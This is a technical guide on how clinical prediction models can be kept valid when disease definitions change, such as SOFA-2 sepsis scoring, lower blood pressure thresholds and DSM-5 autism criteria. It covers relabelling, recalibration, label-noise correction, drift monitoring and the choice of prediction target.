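| SOFA-1 to SOFA-2 (2025) | Scoring of the same six organ systems | Only if they hold urine volume, weight and oxygen fraction | Labelling code and checks for missing values | Relabel the complete records and estimate a correction for the rest |
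| Blood pressure, 140/90 to 130/80 (2017) | Thresholds | Yes from readings, no from diagnosis codes | Two numbers in the code | Relabel, or predict the pressure itself |
| Autism, DSM-IV to DSM-5 (2013) | Criteria that clinicians judge | No | 45 to 60 minutes of reading per child | Reread a sample and estimate a correction |
| Prolonged grief disorder (2022) | A new diagnosis | Only from stored symptom questionnaires | New assessments | Treat old labels as missing and collect new ones |
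| Kidney equation (2021) | Formula | Yes, if they hold creatinine | One formula | Recalculate inputs and labels for all dates |
| ICD-9 to ICD-10 (2015) | Diagnosis codes | Rarely from old codes to new, more often the other way | Conversion tables and a check at every hospital | Merge codes into broader groups |

Merging can work for laboratory results too. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, studied an insurer's records, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Around 2018, laboratories switched from the older MDRD equation for estimating kidney filtration rate (eGFR) to CKD-EPI, and the database stored results from each equation under different names. A model trained on 2017 data to predict a low MDRD result could correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function in 2018 and still be marked wrong, because the patient's low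 result was now recorded under CKD-EPI. The researchers merged all six versions of "low eGFR" into one outcome. A model trained on 2017 data and one trained on 2018 data then both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients. The merged label still mixes two equations, so recalculating eGFR is better when the developer has the creatinine values.

### Step 1: record the definition version

Every stored label needs a note of the edition of the disease definition, the version of the labelling code, and how developers settled any choices the definition leaves open. For sepsis, the note might read "Sepsis-3, SOFA-1, blood cultures only, onset at suspicion time, code version 2.3". Every prediction needs a note of the model version and the definition version the model was trained on. Without these notes, nobody can tell later whether a change in the data came from the patients or the definition.

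The developer should also keep the measurements behind the label. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) lists one advantage of computing outcomes from records, which is that the same definition covers all the training and test data, but the result still depends on how consistently the hospital recorded each item. The guide recommends unit tests (small automatic checks) for unusual cases and for rules that depend on timing. One test for SOFA-2 code could check that an arterial oxygen ratio of 260 scores one point for the lungs. Another could check that a 100 kg patient who passes 45 mL of urine an hour scores one kidney point after 6 hours and two after 12.

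### Step 2: count the discordant patients

The developer applies the old and new criteria to the same recent records and sorts patients by whether they meet both, only the old, only the new, or neither. Records from just before doctors adopt the new criteria are the most useful, because later ones may reflect new testing habits.

A thousand records are enough to estimate the discordant share. If 10% of them change label, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Estimating the model's sensitivity among the added patients takes more records. For a margin of 10 points, a hospital needs about 96 added patients. In Zhu and colleagues' data, SOFA-2 added 6.8% of infected intensive care patients, so finding that many would require about 1,400 records. A margin of 5 points would require about 5,600.

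### Step 3: test the unchanged model

The developer scores the existing model on the new labels, for all patients and then for the added and dropped patients separately. The most informative figure is the AUROC for separating the added patients from patients who don't have the disease under the new rule. If it is close to 0.5, the model can't separate the two groups.

Developers can also train a new model on the new labels and compare it with the old model on the same patients. Ji and colleagues showed why this is better than comparing a model's score this year with its score last year. They tested 1,010 combinations of outcome and year, and in 98 of them a newly trained model clearly beat the previous year's model on the new year's patients. The year-on-year comparison flagged 72 combinations, but only 37 of these were among the 98.

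Colonoscopies in 2020 were one of the cases the year-on-year comparison missed. The share of patients who had one fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, but the 2019 model's AUROC rose, so the comparison showed no problem. A model trained on 2020 data did much better still. In other cases, the old model's score fell but a new model did no better, so retraining would not have helped.

Ji and colleagues also searched each combination for groups of patients on whom the old model performed poorly. They found at least one such group in 93.0% of the combinations. When they looked only at the whole population, they found poor performance in 9.7%. A revised disease definition is easier to check because the developer already knows which patients to look at.

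### Step 4: choose the smallest repair that works

| Repair | Enough when | Wrong choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | It does about as well as a newly trained model, including among added patients | Added patients score no higher than patients without the disease |
| Change the alert threshold | Staff see only an alert, and the ranking is right under the new labels | Doctors also use the predicted risk |
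| Recalibrate | The ranking is right but the risks are too high or too low | The model ranks the new category too low |
| Relabel everything and retrain | Records hold what the new rule needs, and the inputs can identify the added patients | The inputs lack a key measurement, such as urine output |
| Withdraw the model | Its errors could harm patients and no other repair is ready | Doctors would lose a tool that still finds most cases |

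Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its output. The usual method works on the odds of disease, p / (1 − p), and fits two numbers, a and b, to a sample of newly labeled patients:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

If b is 1 and a multiplies the odds by 4/3, a patient's risk rises from 20% to 25%, and another's from 60% to 67%. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order of risk, so AUROC does not change.

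Recalibration gives patients with the same old score the same new score, so it can't correct a ranking that is wrong for the new category. Suppose the old model gives many patients a risk of 10%. Under the new definition, seven-eighths of them have a 10% risk, but the rest belong to the added category and have a 50% risk. Their average risk is 15%, so recalibration gives all of them 15%. The model looks perfectly calibrated at that score, but its estimate for the added patients is less than a third of their true risk. A patient whom the old model put at 20% will still rank above the added patients.

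Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found the same pattern in practice. Only 15 of the 4,457 publications they screened had tried to repair a clinical model after its data changed over time. Calibration had worsened in all 11 studies that examined it, but the ranking of patients had worsened in only 3 of the 12 that examined it. Recalibration restored calibration in every study that tried it but often did not improve ranking. Retraining often improved calibration no more than recalibration did. After one hospital changed its record system, retraining preserved ranking, and so did having clinicians group the model's inputs by hand into medical concepts, but mapping the codes automatically did not help.

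The review does not list revised disease definitions among the causes of change, so its results are only indirect evidence here. They still support trying recalibration first when the model ranks patients well.

One group in the review automated the choice between no update, recalibration and retraining. Its procedure picks the simplest method that performs statistically indistinguishably from the more complex ones. After a revision, the procedure could easily pick too weak an update, because the patients added by the new definition may be too few to affect the overall result. A developer who uses such a procedure should also run it on those patients alone.

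A developer who retrains must also choose how far back the training data should go. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) simulated this choice with six sources of medical data. At each date, it trained one model on all the data up to then and another on only the four most recent periods, then tested both on all later periods. Using the full history was best in many cases, but the recent window did better on some datasets. After a revision, older labels still follow the old rule, so a developer has little choice but to use a short window unless they relabel the older data, which makes both options available.

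Withdrawal is sometimes the right choice, at least temporarily. Ji and colleagues cite a sepsis alert system at the University of Michigan's hospital. It began to give spurious alerts in April 2020, when the pandemic changed who was admitted, and the hospital had to turn it off. A hospital might also withdraw a model if it lacks both the labels and the legal permission to retrain it.

### Step 5: run the old and new models side by side

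The new model should score patients for a while without showing doctors the results. The developer can then compare it with the old model on both sets of labels, count how many alerts would appear or disappear, and ask clinicians to read the charts of patients that only one model flags. A hospital with 50 added patients a month would need about two months to collect the 96 patients from Step 2.

The hospital should switch the model, the score calculators that feed it and the monitoring labels on the same day. Otherwise a model trained on SOFA-1 scores may start to receive SOFA-2 scores.

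Butler and colleagues distinguish fixed models from adaptive ones, which keep learning from new data after a hospital starts using them. After a revision, an adaptive model would train on mixed labels, which seem to have hurt the retrained sepsis model. The developer should therefore pause automatic updates until the old records are relabelled. Butler and colleagues also note that privacy law can prevent retraining, since a retrained model might memorize personal information.

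### Step 6: tell the users

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to flag a model's status, used at the Mayo Clinic with a model that predicts which patients will need palliative care. Clinicians see one of four colored messages. Blue means that all is well, and green means that the layout has changed slightly. Yellow means that performance may be worse, for example because scores are a day old, and clinicians decide whether to use them. Red means that they should not use the tool until the team has fixed it.

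A hospital that adopts SOFA-2 before its sepsis model is ready could use the yellow message. The message should state what the model predicts and which patients it may miss, for example: "This alert predicts sepsis under the 1996 SOFA score. It may miss heavier patients with low urine output." With only a general warning about reduced accuracy, a nurse would not know which patients to check more carefully.

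### Correcting old labels from a sample

When a program can't compute the new label, the developer can have clinicians relabel a random sample and use it to estimate how the new labels relate to the old ones. If one group, such as children with PDD-NOS, is especially likely to change label, the developer can include extra members of it in the sample, provided the analysis weights them back to their true share.

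Clinicians with time to review more charts can then choose the ones whose labels are most likely to be wrong. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) proposes ranking records by how likely the label is to be correct and how hard the case is to label. In tests on everyday photographs and medical images, cleaning the labels reduced the harm from errors. Records picked this way can't replace the random sample, because they would make label changes look more common than they are.

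A transition matrix is one way to use the sample. It treats the old labels as noisy copies of the new ones and records how often each new label appears with each old one. Suppose a hospital did not store urine output, so a nurse reads the paper charts of 1,000 patients and finds 200 with sepsis under SOFA-2. These are invented figures:

| | Had the old label | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis under SOFA-2 | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 200 |
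| No sepsis under SOFA-2 | 80 (10%) | 720 (90%) | 800 |

The percentages are the transition matrix. If q is a patient's chance of sepsis under the new rule, the chance of having the old label is

p = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), so q = (p − 0.1) / 0.7

If the old model gives a patient a 24% risk, the patient's risk under the new rule is therefore 20%. If the model gives 5%, the formula produces a negative risk, a sign that these percentages do not apply to every patient.

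The developer can also use the matrix during training. The review *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024) explains that multiplying the training errors by the inverse of the matrix gives an unbiased estimate of the errors on the true labels. It adds that such network changes are less common in medical research because samples are small.

Like recalibration, a single matrix for all patients leaves them in the same order, because q always rises with p in the formula. To change the ranking, the matrix has to differ between kinds of patient. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) gives this more general form, with percentages that depend on the patient's data. Splitting the invented sample by body weight shows the difference this makes.

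| Patients | SOFA-2 cases in the sample | Cases that had the old label | Non-cases that had the old label | New risk if the old model gives 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Under 90 kg | 150 | 90% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 90 kg or more | 50 | 50% | 10% | 35% |

The heavier patient's risk is now twice the lighter patient's, although the old model scored them equally. But only 50 of the cases are in the heavier group, so the 50% figure could be off by 14 points either way. That uncertainty alone could put the corrected risk anywhere from 26% to 54%.

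Tests on images show that using one matrix for every case can work badly. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), methods based on a single matrix did far worse when errors depended on the image than when they were random. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024), which used pictures of tiny crustaceans, reports poor results even with the true matrix, which the team knew from checking the labels by hand. A single matrix is particularly unsuited to a revised disease definition, because the patient's own measurements determine whether the label changes.

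### Learning which old labels to trust

*Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2023) describes a method that doesn't require choosing the groups in advance. It starts with a small set of patients who have both the recorded label and a correct one, for example from a chart review. One neural network learns to predict the disease. Another learns to predict, from a patient's data and recorded label, whether that label is correct. Both networks then train on all the records, with less weight on labels that are probably wrong. The method gives extra weight to groups with many wrong labels so that they aren't underrepresented in training.

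The researchers tested the method on intensive care records from Boston, among other data. For predicting acute respiratory failure, it scored 0.84 on a measure that combines AUROC with fairness between groups, compared with 0.81 for the next best method. They had added the label errors themselves and treated the original labels as correct, and a real revision could produce a more complicated pattern of errors. They warn that the method may not help groups that are underrepresented in the small set, so the chart review has to include enough of the patients whose labels are most likely to change.

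Some methods don't need correct labels. *Addressing label noise for electronic health records* adapts several from image recognition, including label smoothing, which makes a model less certain of every label it learns. These methods are poorly suited to a revised disease definition, because the old labels may be consistent with the old definition and so contain no information about the new one.

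### Training with both definition versions

A developer who has old labels on some records and new labels on others can give the model the definition version as an extra input. During training, the model learns how the answer depends on the version, and in use the hospital always sets it to the new one. In a simple regression, the developer must add interaction terms so that the version can change the effect of other inputs, such as body weight. Otherwise the version only adds a constant to everyone's score, which is another form of recalibration. Decision trees and neural networks can learn these interactions without added terms.

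The main danger is that the version of the definition also reveals the record's date. If every record since January 2021 is labelled under the new definition, the model may learn the pandemic's effects as effects of the new definition. Relabelling even a few hundred older records helps separate the two effects, especially if each patient then appears twice, once under each version.

Developers can also train one model to predict both the old and new labels. Its early layers learn patterns useful for both, and it has a separate output for each definition. Records from patients without a new label can still be used to train the shared layers. This should help most when new labels are scarce and the two definitions have much in common.

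No clinical study appears to have tested either method on two editions of a disease definition. The closest evidence comes from models that predict several different outcomes:

- **Cancer:** *Learning Clinical Outcomes from Heterogeneous Genomic Data Sources* (2019) reports that predicting survival as well as the return or growth of the cancer always improved predictions of the latter. Some patients' records showed a death but no earlier progression, so the survival label added information.
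- **Surgery:** in *Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications* (2020), a single model for nine complications did not differ significantly from nine separate models when all of them used only data from before the operation.
- **Chest X-rays:** Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, concluded that models did badly on other datasets because the labels differed, not the images. When they encouraged a network to treat findings from different datasets as the same task, the results varied from finding to finding.

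The X-ray result is a reason to keep separate outputs for old and new labels until the data show that one output can serve both. For most developers, a chart review of a random sample is the best first step, because all these methods need some new labels and developers can use the same sample to test whichever method they choose.

### Why drift monitors can miss a revision

Hospitals often monitor a model by checking whether its inputs or predictions have changed. Neither changes when a panel publishes a new definition, because the patients and the model are the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that, in general, any monitoring statistic calculated only from the inputs keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do, even if the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), changes. When the researchers changed only that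 relation, none of the paper's measures changed at all.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) shows the same problem in fraud data. The researchers left the inputs unchanged and gradually relabeled fraud cases as honest, until the fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%. Their monitor detected nothing in any of five periods. Neither study used medical data, but the argument applies to any model.

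A Mayo Clinic team checks charts of 126 model inputs and the predicted risks twice a week. The team noticed that results for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, were appearing less often, and found that the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code. The charts would not have shown a change if a panel had instead revised the troponin level that counts as a heart attack.

Monitoring with labels can fail too. If the hospital still runs SOFA-1 labelling code each month, the model's AUROC will look stable long after doctors have switched to SOFA-2. When someone updates the code, the AUROC may drop suddenly. Billing codes are risky as labels too, because coders may take years to adopt new criteria.

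Even with new labels, a monitor can misidentify the cause of a change in the data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends testing first for a change in the share of patients with the label, and testing for concept shift only if there is none. Most revisions change that share, so the procedure would stop at the first test and treat the revision as a prevalence shift. A better check for revisions, which the paper also suggests, is to test whether patients with the label look different from before, as they often will after a revision.

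The simplest safeguard is to assign someone to follow the bodies that set the definition. A new edition, or even a draft, should trigger Step 2 even if the monitor hasn't raised an alarm.

### What reporting guidelines ask

Journals and reviewers use checklists to judge papers on prediction models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 27-item reporting checklist, requires researchers to define the outcome clearly and explain how and when they assessed it and why they chose it. They must also report the dates of the data and any differences in outcome between the development and test data. Researchers who update a model during testing must describe the update and its results.

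The checklist does not explicitly cover the edition of the disease criteria or the version of the labelling code, so researchers who name only "Sepsis-3" could reasonably claim to have defined their outcome. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedic research, is slightly more specific. Researchers following it should report how they defined the outcome, for example by established clinical criteria or a registry's definition.

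*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a model's quality and the risk that its reported performance is biased. Its users answer whether the researchers defined and assessed outcomes "in a similar way for all participants". For a training set with mixed labels, the answer should be no. Users also judge whether the outcome's definition matches their intended use. A hospital that has adopted SOFA-2 should therefore record a concern about any model trained and tested on SOFA-1 labels, even if the original study was done well.

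## What a model should be asked to predict

Relabelling, recalibration and retraining all keep the official label as the model's target. A developer can also choose a different target at the start that a revision is less likely to affect. The main alternatives are the measurements behind the label, with the official rule applied afterwards; an outcome, such as death or the need for a ventilator; and the decision a clinician should take. The table shows how three of the revisions would affect each target.

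| Target | SOFA-2 | Blood pressure, 130/80 | Autism under DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official label | Relabel and retrain, if the records allow it | Relabel and retrain | Reread files or reassess children |
| Measurements, then the rule | Update the rule, if the model forecasts everything SOFA-2 scores | Update two numbers | Not possible from ordinary records |
| Outcome | Death or organ support: no change unless doctors treat differently | Heart attack or stroke: no change unless more people take drugs | Everyday skills at a later age: no change, but few records contain them |
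| Decision | When to start antibiotics: probably little change | Whether to prescribe drugs: changed for about 2% of adults, while the label changed for about 14% | Whether to refer for assessment: probably little change |

### The official label

The criteria for an official label are public, so a doctor who reads "risk of sepsis" can look up what it means, and researchers can compare models. Trials often enroll patients by the same criteria, so evidence about treatment applies to the patients the model flags. Predicting the onset of sepsis a few hours ahead is still the most active line of work in the field, according to the review *Progress in sepsis prediction models*.

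The main objection to predicting a disease label is that the label goes out of date at the next revision, and researchers do not agree on it even between revisions. The review *Before Sepsis Strikes* found six models whose main target was sepsis after abdominal surgery. Three defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, one by diagnosis codes, one by an older rule with inflammatory signs, and one by the Sepsis-3 task force's quick bedside score. When its developers tested the code-based model on Sepsis-3 labels from another database, its AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.782. Both the label and the patients had changed, so it is not known how much of the drop came from each.

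For autism, it would be a weak answer for supporters of the official label to say that relabelling often takes little work and that a developer can make the target clear by stating the edition and the code.

### Labels on which two definitions agree

A developer who expects a revision could rely on cases whose label does not depend on the definition used. Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders*, applied Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event to 96,992 adults admitted through the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Of the 10,175 patients who met Sepsis-3, 5,308 (52.2%) also met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which normally requires four days of antibiotics. Those who met only Sepsis-3 more often had chronic kidney or liver disease, clotting disorders or bleeding, all of which can raise a SOFA score without an infection.

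The team trained a neural network on each label and a third, "consensus" model on a label that combined the two. The separate models each had an AUROC of 0.88, and the consensus model had 0.90. At 80% specificity, sensitivity rose from about 81% to 83.7%.

The consensus model's gain may come from its label, because the team scored it on the combined label and not on the labels the other models had to predict. Patients who meet both definitions are probably clearer cases that any model would find more easily. Under Sepsis-3, the team had also set aside about 12% of patients because their status was uncertain. Even when a patient's two labels agreed, specificity was only 47% to 70% among patients with the chronic conditions that complicate the definitions.

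Agreement labels should remain fairly reliable after a revision, since a patient who meets two existing definitions is likely to meet a third. But a hospital still has to decide what to do about patients whose labels disagree. A developer who trains only on patients whose labels agree excludes nearly half of the Sepsis-3 cases in Boston, and the model's scores for similar patients will be unreliable. The developer should at least include those patients in testing and report the results under each definition.

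### Models that relearn the definition

Official labels can cause problems even when nobody revises them. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) examines cases where a program computes the label from measurements that the model also receives as inputs. The model can then score almost perfectly by reconstructing the known rule.

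The clearest example is the liver part of SOFA, which depends on a single blood test, bilirubin. Researchers trained a neural network on data from 620 surgical intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. It had 43 inputs, including bilirubin, and gave the right liver score for 97% of the test data. The researchers then hid bilirubin from the trained network by setting it to its average value. The network predicted a score of zero 99.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about what always predicting zero would achieve.

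Hagmann and colleagues correctly conclude that the network had failed to learn other ways of recognizing a failing liver, but there may have been little else to learn. A second network, trained without bilirubin from the start, also reached only 76%. The more useful warning for developers is that the first network's 97% accuracy did not show how completely it depended on one test.

To find such cases, the team fits a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. In the simplest form,

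predicted label = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

The procedure has two steps:

1. Search the candidate inputs for the simplest model that reproduces the label almost perfectly.
2. Add the remaining inputs. If their curves go flat, the inputs from step 1 define the label.

The second step separates inputs that define the label from inputs that only correlate with it, because a strong correlation does not flatten the other curves. The table gives the share of variation in each label that the additive models explained.

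| Label | Defining inputs found | With them | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 100% | 26% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and 24-hour urine output | 95% | 25% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 98% | 6% |

Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction as well as infection, but in Mannheim 98% of the observations with a suspected infection already had at least two SOFA points. The "sepsis" label there therefore recorded little more than whether doctors suspected an infection, which explains the last row.

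The procedure also works on a finished model when the developer has neither its code nor its training data. The developer fits the curves to the model's predictions instead of the labels. After a revision, the curves would show which old thresholds the model has copied. A model that had learned the SOFA-1 lung score would show a step at an oxygen ratio of 300, the old threshold for the second point, which SOFA-2 lowers to 225. If the curves reproduce only the old scoring table, a calculator with the new table is a cheaper and safer replacement than a retrained model.

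The result suggests a different priority in Mannheim. A new rule for suspected infection could change many sepsis labels there, while a new organ score would probably change few unless many patients had barely two points. A revision can also leave a model without data it needs. If new criteria no longer use a test, doctors may order it less often, and a model that depends on it will begin to fail.

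Most of these experiments predicted a score from measurements of the same period. Hagmann and colleagues expect the same problem in models that predict hours ahead, because a patient's bilirubin today is a good predictor of tomorrow's, but they did not test this.

### The measurements behind the label

Hagmann's team suggested forecasting the measurements and applying the definition afterwards. Their Heidelberg group tried this the following year in *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare* (Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues, 2024). They trained models to use 24 hours of intensive care data to forecast the next 24 hours, covering 131 clinical variables at a Boston hospital and 98 in a database of more than 200 American hospitals. They could then use the same forecasts to compute SOFA or SAPS-II severity scores or apply the Sepsis-3 definition, without retraining the models.

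The best argument for having a model predict measurements is that when a disease definition is revised, developers can keep the model and change only the short program that applies the definition. For example, they can compare the same predicted blood pressure with the old threshold and the new one. Doctors can also see which organ the model predicts will fail.

The more flexible approach seems to lose little accuracy. The team compared its best forecaster with a similar network trained to predict the SOFA score directly. In Boston, the average squared error was 2.70 for the forecaster and 2.59 for the direct model. In the larger database, it was 2.29 for the forecaster and 2.67 for the direct model. These correspond to a typical error of about one and a half points, which is large when the diagnosis depends on a rise of two points.

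The comparison may slightly favor the forecaster. The team ignored the forecaster's predictions for tests that nobody performed, and gives this as a possible reason for the forecaster's better result in the larger database. A hospital can't ignore those predictions on a live ward, because nobody knows in advance which tests doctors will order.

Applying a rule to a single forecast also discards uncertainty. Suppose a model expects a patient's creatinine to reach 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The rule gives two SOFA points at 2.0, so the forecast yields a plain "no", although the chance of reaching 2.0 is 31%. A better method is to simulate many possible futures for the patient, Z₁ to Z_N, and count how many meet version v of the rule:

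P(disease under version v) ≈ (1/N) Σ g_v(Zᵢ)

The simulations have to capture how the measurements move together, since SOFA adds up six organs.

The most serious objection is that the new rule may require measurements the model never forecast. A model built in 2015 to forecast the four SIRS signs would have forecast none of the values used to calculate a SOFA score. Developers can reduce this risk by forecasting far more measurements than the current rule requires, as the Heidelberg group did. Even then, these forecasts can't establish "suspected infection", which is half of the Sepsis-3 definition, because it depends on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics. Staniek and colleagues avoided this problem by testing sepsis predictions only on patients whose doctors had already suspected an infection. For autism, there is no series of measurements to forecast.

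### An outcome

Revising a disease's definition does not change whether a patient died or began dialysis. Such outcomes also matter to patients in themselves, whereas a two-point rise in SOFA, an organ-failure score, matters only as a sign of something else.

Developers still have to choose which deaths to count. Prescott (2025), in *Concordance of 30-Day Mortality and In-Hospital Mortality or Hospice Discharge*, covers 37,200 sepsis patients at 67 Michigan hospitals. Of these patients, 11.6% died in hospital and 19.3% died within 30 days of admission. Hospitals discharged 7.5% to hospice care, and about two-thirds of that group died within 30 days. A hospital that sends more dying patients to hospice will therefore record fewer in-hospital deaths, even if no more patients survive.

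Taylor, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Outcome Selection on the Performance of Prediction Models*, measured how much the choice of outcome affects a model's performance. They built four regression models using data from the first 24 hours of 52,184 admissions with suspected infection at 12 hospitals in the southeastern United States. Each model predicted a different outcome: death in hospital (4% of admissions), death in hospital or more than 72 hours in intensive care (13%), death within 30 days (7%) and death within 90 days (11%). They trained the models on admissions from 2014 to 2016 and tested them on admissions from 2017. The table gives AUROC.

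| Model trained to predict | Its own outcome | Death within 30 days | Death within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Death in hospital or a long intensive care stay | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Best of the four models | | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Taylor and colleagues emphasize the drop along each row, up to 0.14. Part of that drop occurs because deaths within 90 days are harder for any model to predict. The intensive care model scored 0.09 lower than the best model for that outcome, and the hospital death model scored 0.04 lower. Both gaps are larger than the 0.001 drop from using old sepsis labels in the simulated revision, so a poorly chosen outcome could do more harm than an outdated definition.

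Calibration was also worse. Among patients with a predicted risk of 25%, 42% died within 90 days when the prediction came from the hospital death model, and 18% when it came from the intensive care model. Doctors have discretion over who enters intensive care, and the number of free beds affects their choice, so a long stay partly reflects local practice.

The most serious problem with predicting outcomes is that treatment changes them. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit. One algorithm learned that asthma lowered the risk. The labels were correct, and patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home,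 they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

Tal argues that doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care, while the labels recorded deaths under the care people actually received. He calls this mismatch "target specification bias". Better record-keeping can't remove it, because nobody can observe what would have happened under equal care. Developers have to estimate those outcomes, using assumptions about why doctors treated some patients more intensively than others.

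A change in diagnostic criteria can indirectly reduce the accuracy of a model that predicts outcomes such as strokes. If the 130/80 threshold leads doctors to treat more people whose systolic pressure is 135, those people should have fewer strokes, and a model trained on earlier records will overstate their risk. The drop in strokes would happen gradually, and a hospital can measure it by counting strokes the same way before and after the revision.

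### The decision a clinician should take

An alert is useful only if it changes what somebody does, so a developer could train the model to predict the right action. Decisions can also change less than diagnoses when a disease's definition is revised. For example, the 2017 blood pressure guideline changed far fewer drug recommendations than diagnoses.

*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the official onset of sepsis matches the time when clinicians would start treatment. The researchers wrote case descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis, and 153 clinicians at three medical centers said when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before onset under Sepsis-3 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that perfectly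 predicted Sepsis-3 onset six hours ahead would therefore alert clinicians an hour after the average time they chose.

In Kamran and colleagues' study of Epic's first sepsis model, 84.8% of cases showed signs of treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. Newer models may do better. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version, its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

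The survey included only patients who had sepsis. Clinicians who start antibiotics seven hours early will also treat many patients who turn out not to have it, and the survey did not count them. Its eight cases are also too few to show which kinds of patient produce the gap.

Clinicians' recommendations can also be wrong. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* examined 34,087 patients and suggests that, for many people with suspected sepsis, giving antibiotics within the guideline's deadlines may not improve short-term survival. A model trained to imitate the guideline would still have learned those deadlines. Training on what doctors actually did is even worse, because the model can learn to detect that treatment has begun, as the first version of Epic's model partly did.

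Supporters of this target can answer that the model should predict the benefit of acting and leave opinion about it aside. For antibiotics, this would be

benefit = P(death if doctors wait) − P(death if they treat now)

Suppose waiting raises one patient's risk of death from 28% to 30% and another's from 5% to 10%. A model that predicts death would rank the first patient higher, but the second has more to gain from an early alert. Redefining sepsis would not change these risks. However, each patient either waits or gets treated, so estimating what would have happened otherwise requires a randomized trial or strong assumptions. Few hospitals have such a trial or can justify the assumptions for most decisions.

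For now, clinicians' decisions are more useful for testing a model than for training one. A developer can train the model on the official label or on measurements, then check how many alerts arrive before clinicians would have acted and how many of the flagged patients needed treatment.

### A better measure or a new concept

How far a developer should follow a revision depends on what the panel changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows two terms from the social sciences. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and an operationalization is a procedure for measuring it indirectly, such as recording a person's income. In medicine, the disease concept is the construct and the diagnostic criteria are its operationalization. A panel can improve the criteria for the same concept, or it can give a new concept the old name.

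The two kinds of change require different arguments. Jacobs and Wallach hold that when people agree on a concept but not on how to measure it, they are disputing the assumptions behind the measurement, while people who disagree about the concept itself are disputing values.

Tal describes timekeeping as a field that separates the definition of a unit from the methods used to measure it. The official definition of a second refers to an undisturbed cesium atom, which no laboratory can produce. More than a dozen atomic clocks approximate this definition, and physicists estimate how far each one departs from it, so they can build a better clock without changing the definition.

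SOFA-2 is the revision most like a more accurate clock, because it didn't change the concept of sepsis. Its labels mostly agree with the old ones, roughly as Jacobs and Wallach would expect of a new measure, which should stay close to the old one and differ only where somebody can justify it. But physicists can use theory to work out how wrong each clock is, whereas nobody can observe a dysregulated response to infection, so nobody can show that SOFA-2 is right about the patients on whom the two scores differ. A developer should treat those patients' old labels as doubtful, not as proven errors.

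When the panel lowered the blood pressure threshold for hypertension, it changed its judgement of how much cardiovascular risk deserves a diagnosis. It did not improve any measurement or discover that a reading of 134 meant something else. Evidence can inform the judgement about risk, but values have to settle it, as the continued disagreement between American and European panels suggests. Labels assigned under the old threshold were correct for that threshold. In this case, a developer can separate the measurement from the judgement by having the model predict blood pressure and leaving the threshold to whoever is responsible for setting it.

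Of the three cases, DSM-5 autism is arguably the closest to a new concept. The committee that wrote DSM-5 could say that it was measuring the same condition more consistently. If so, the children with PDD-NOS who lost their diagnosis had been misdiagnosed, and a developer should correct their labels. If DSM-5 instead describes a narrower condition, the old diagnoses were correct for a different category, and the developer should keep both labels and train the model to predict each one separately. The clause that lets people keep an old diagnosis fits the second reading better, but practical concern about services also explains it.

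Developers can get some help from checking a measure against related facts that it does not use, which Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity. For autism, they might look at how well children who meet the old criteria but not the new ones cope at school several years later. If these children resemble those who meet both, the new criteria have probably missed real cases. If they resemble children without autism, the old criteria were probably too broad. This is evidence about where to draw the diagnostic line, but it can't prove what autism is.

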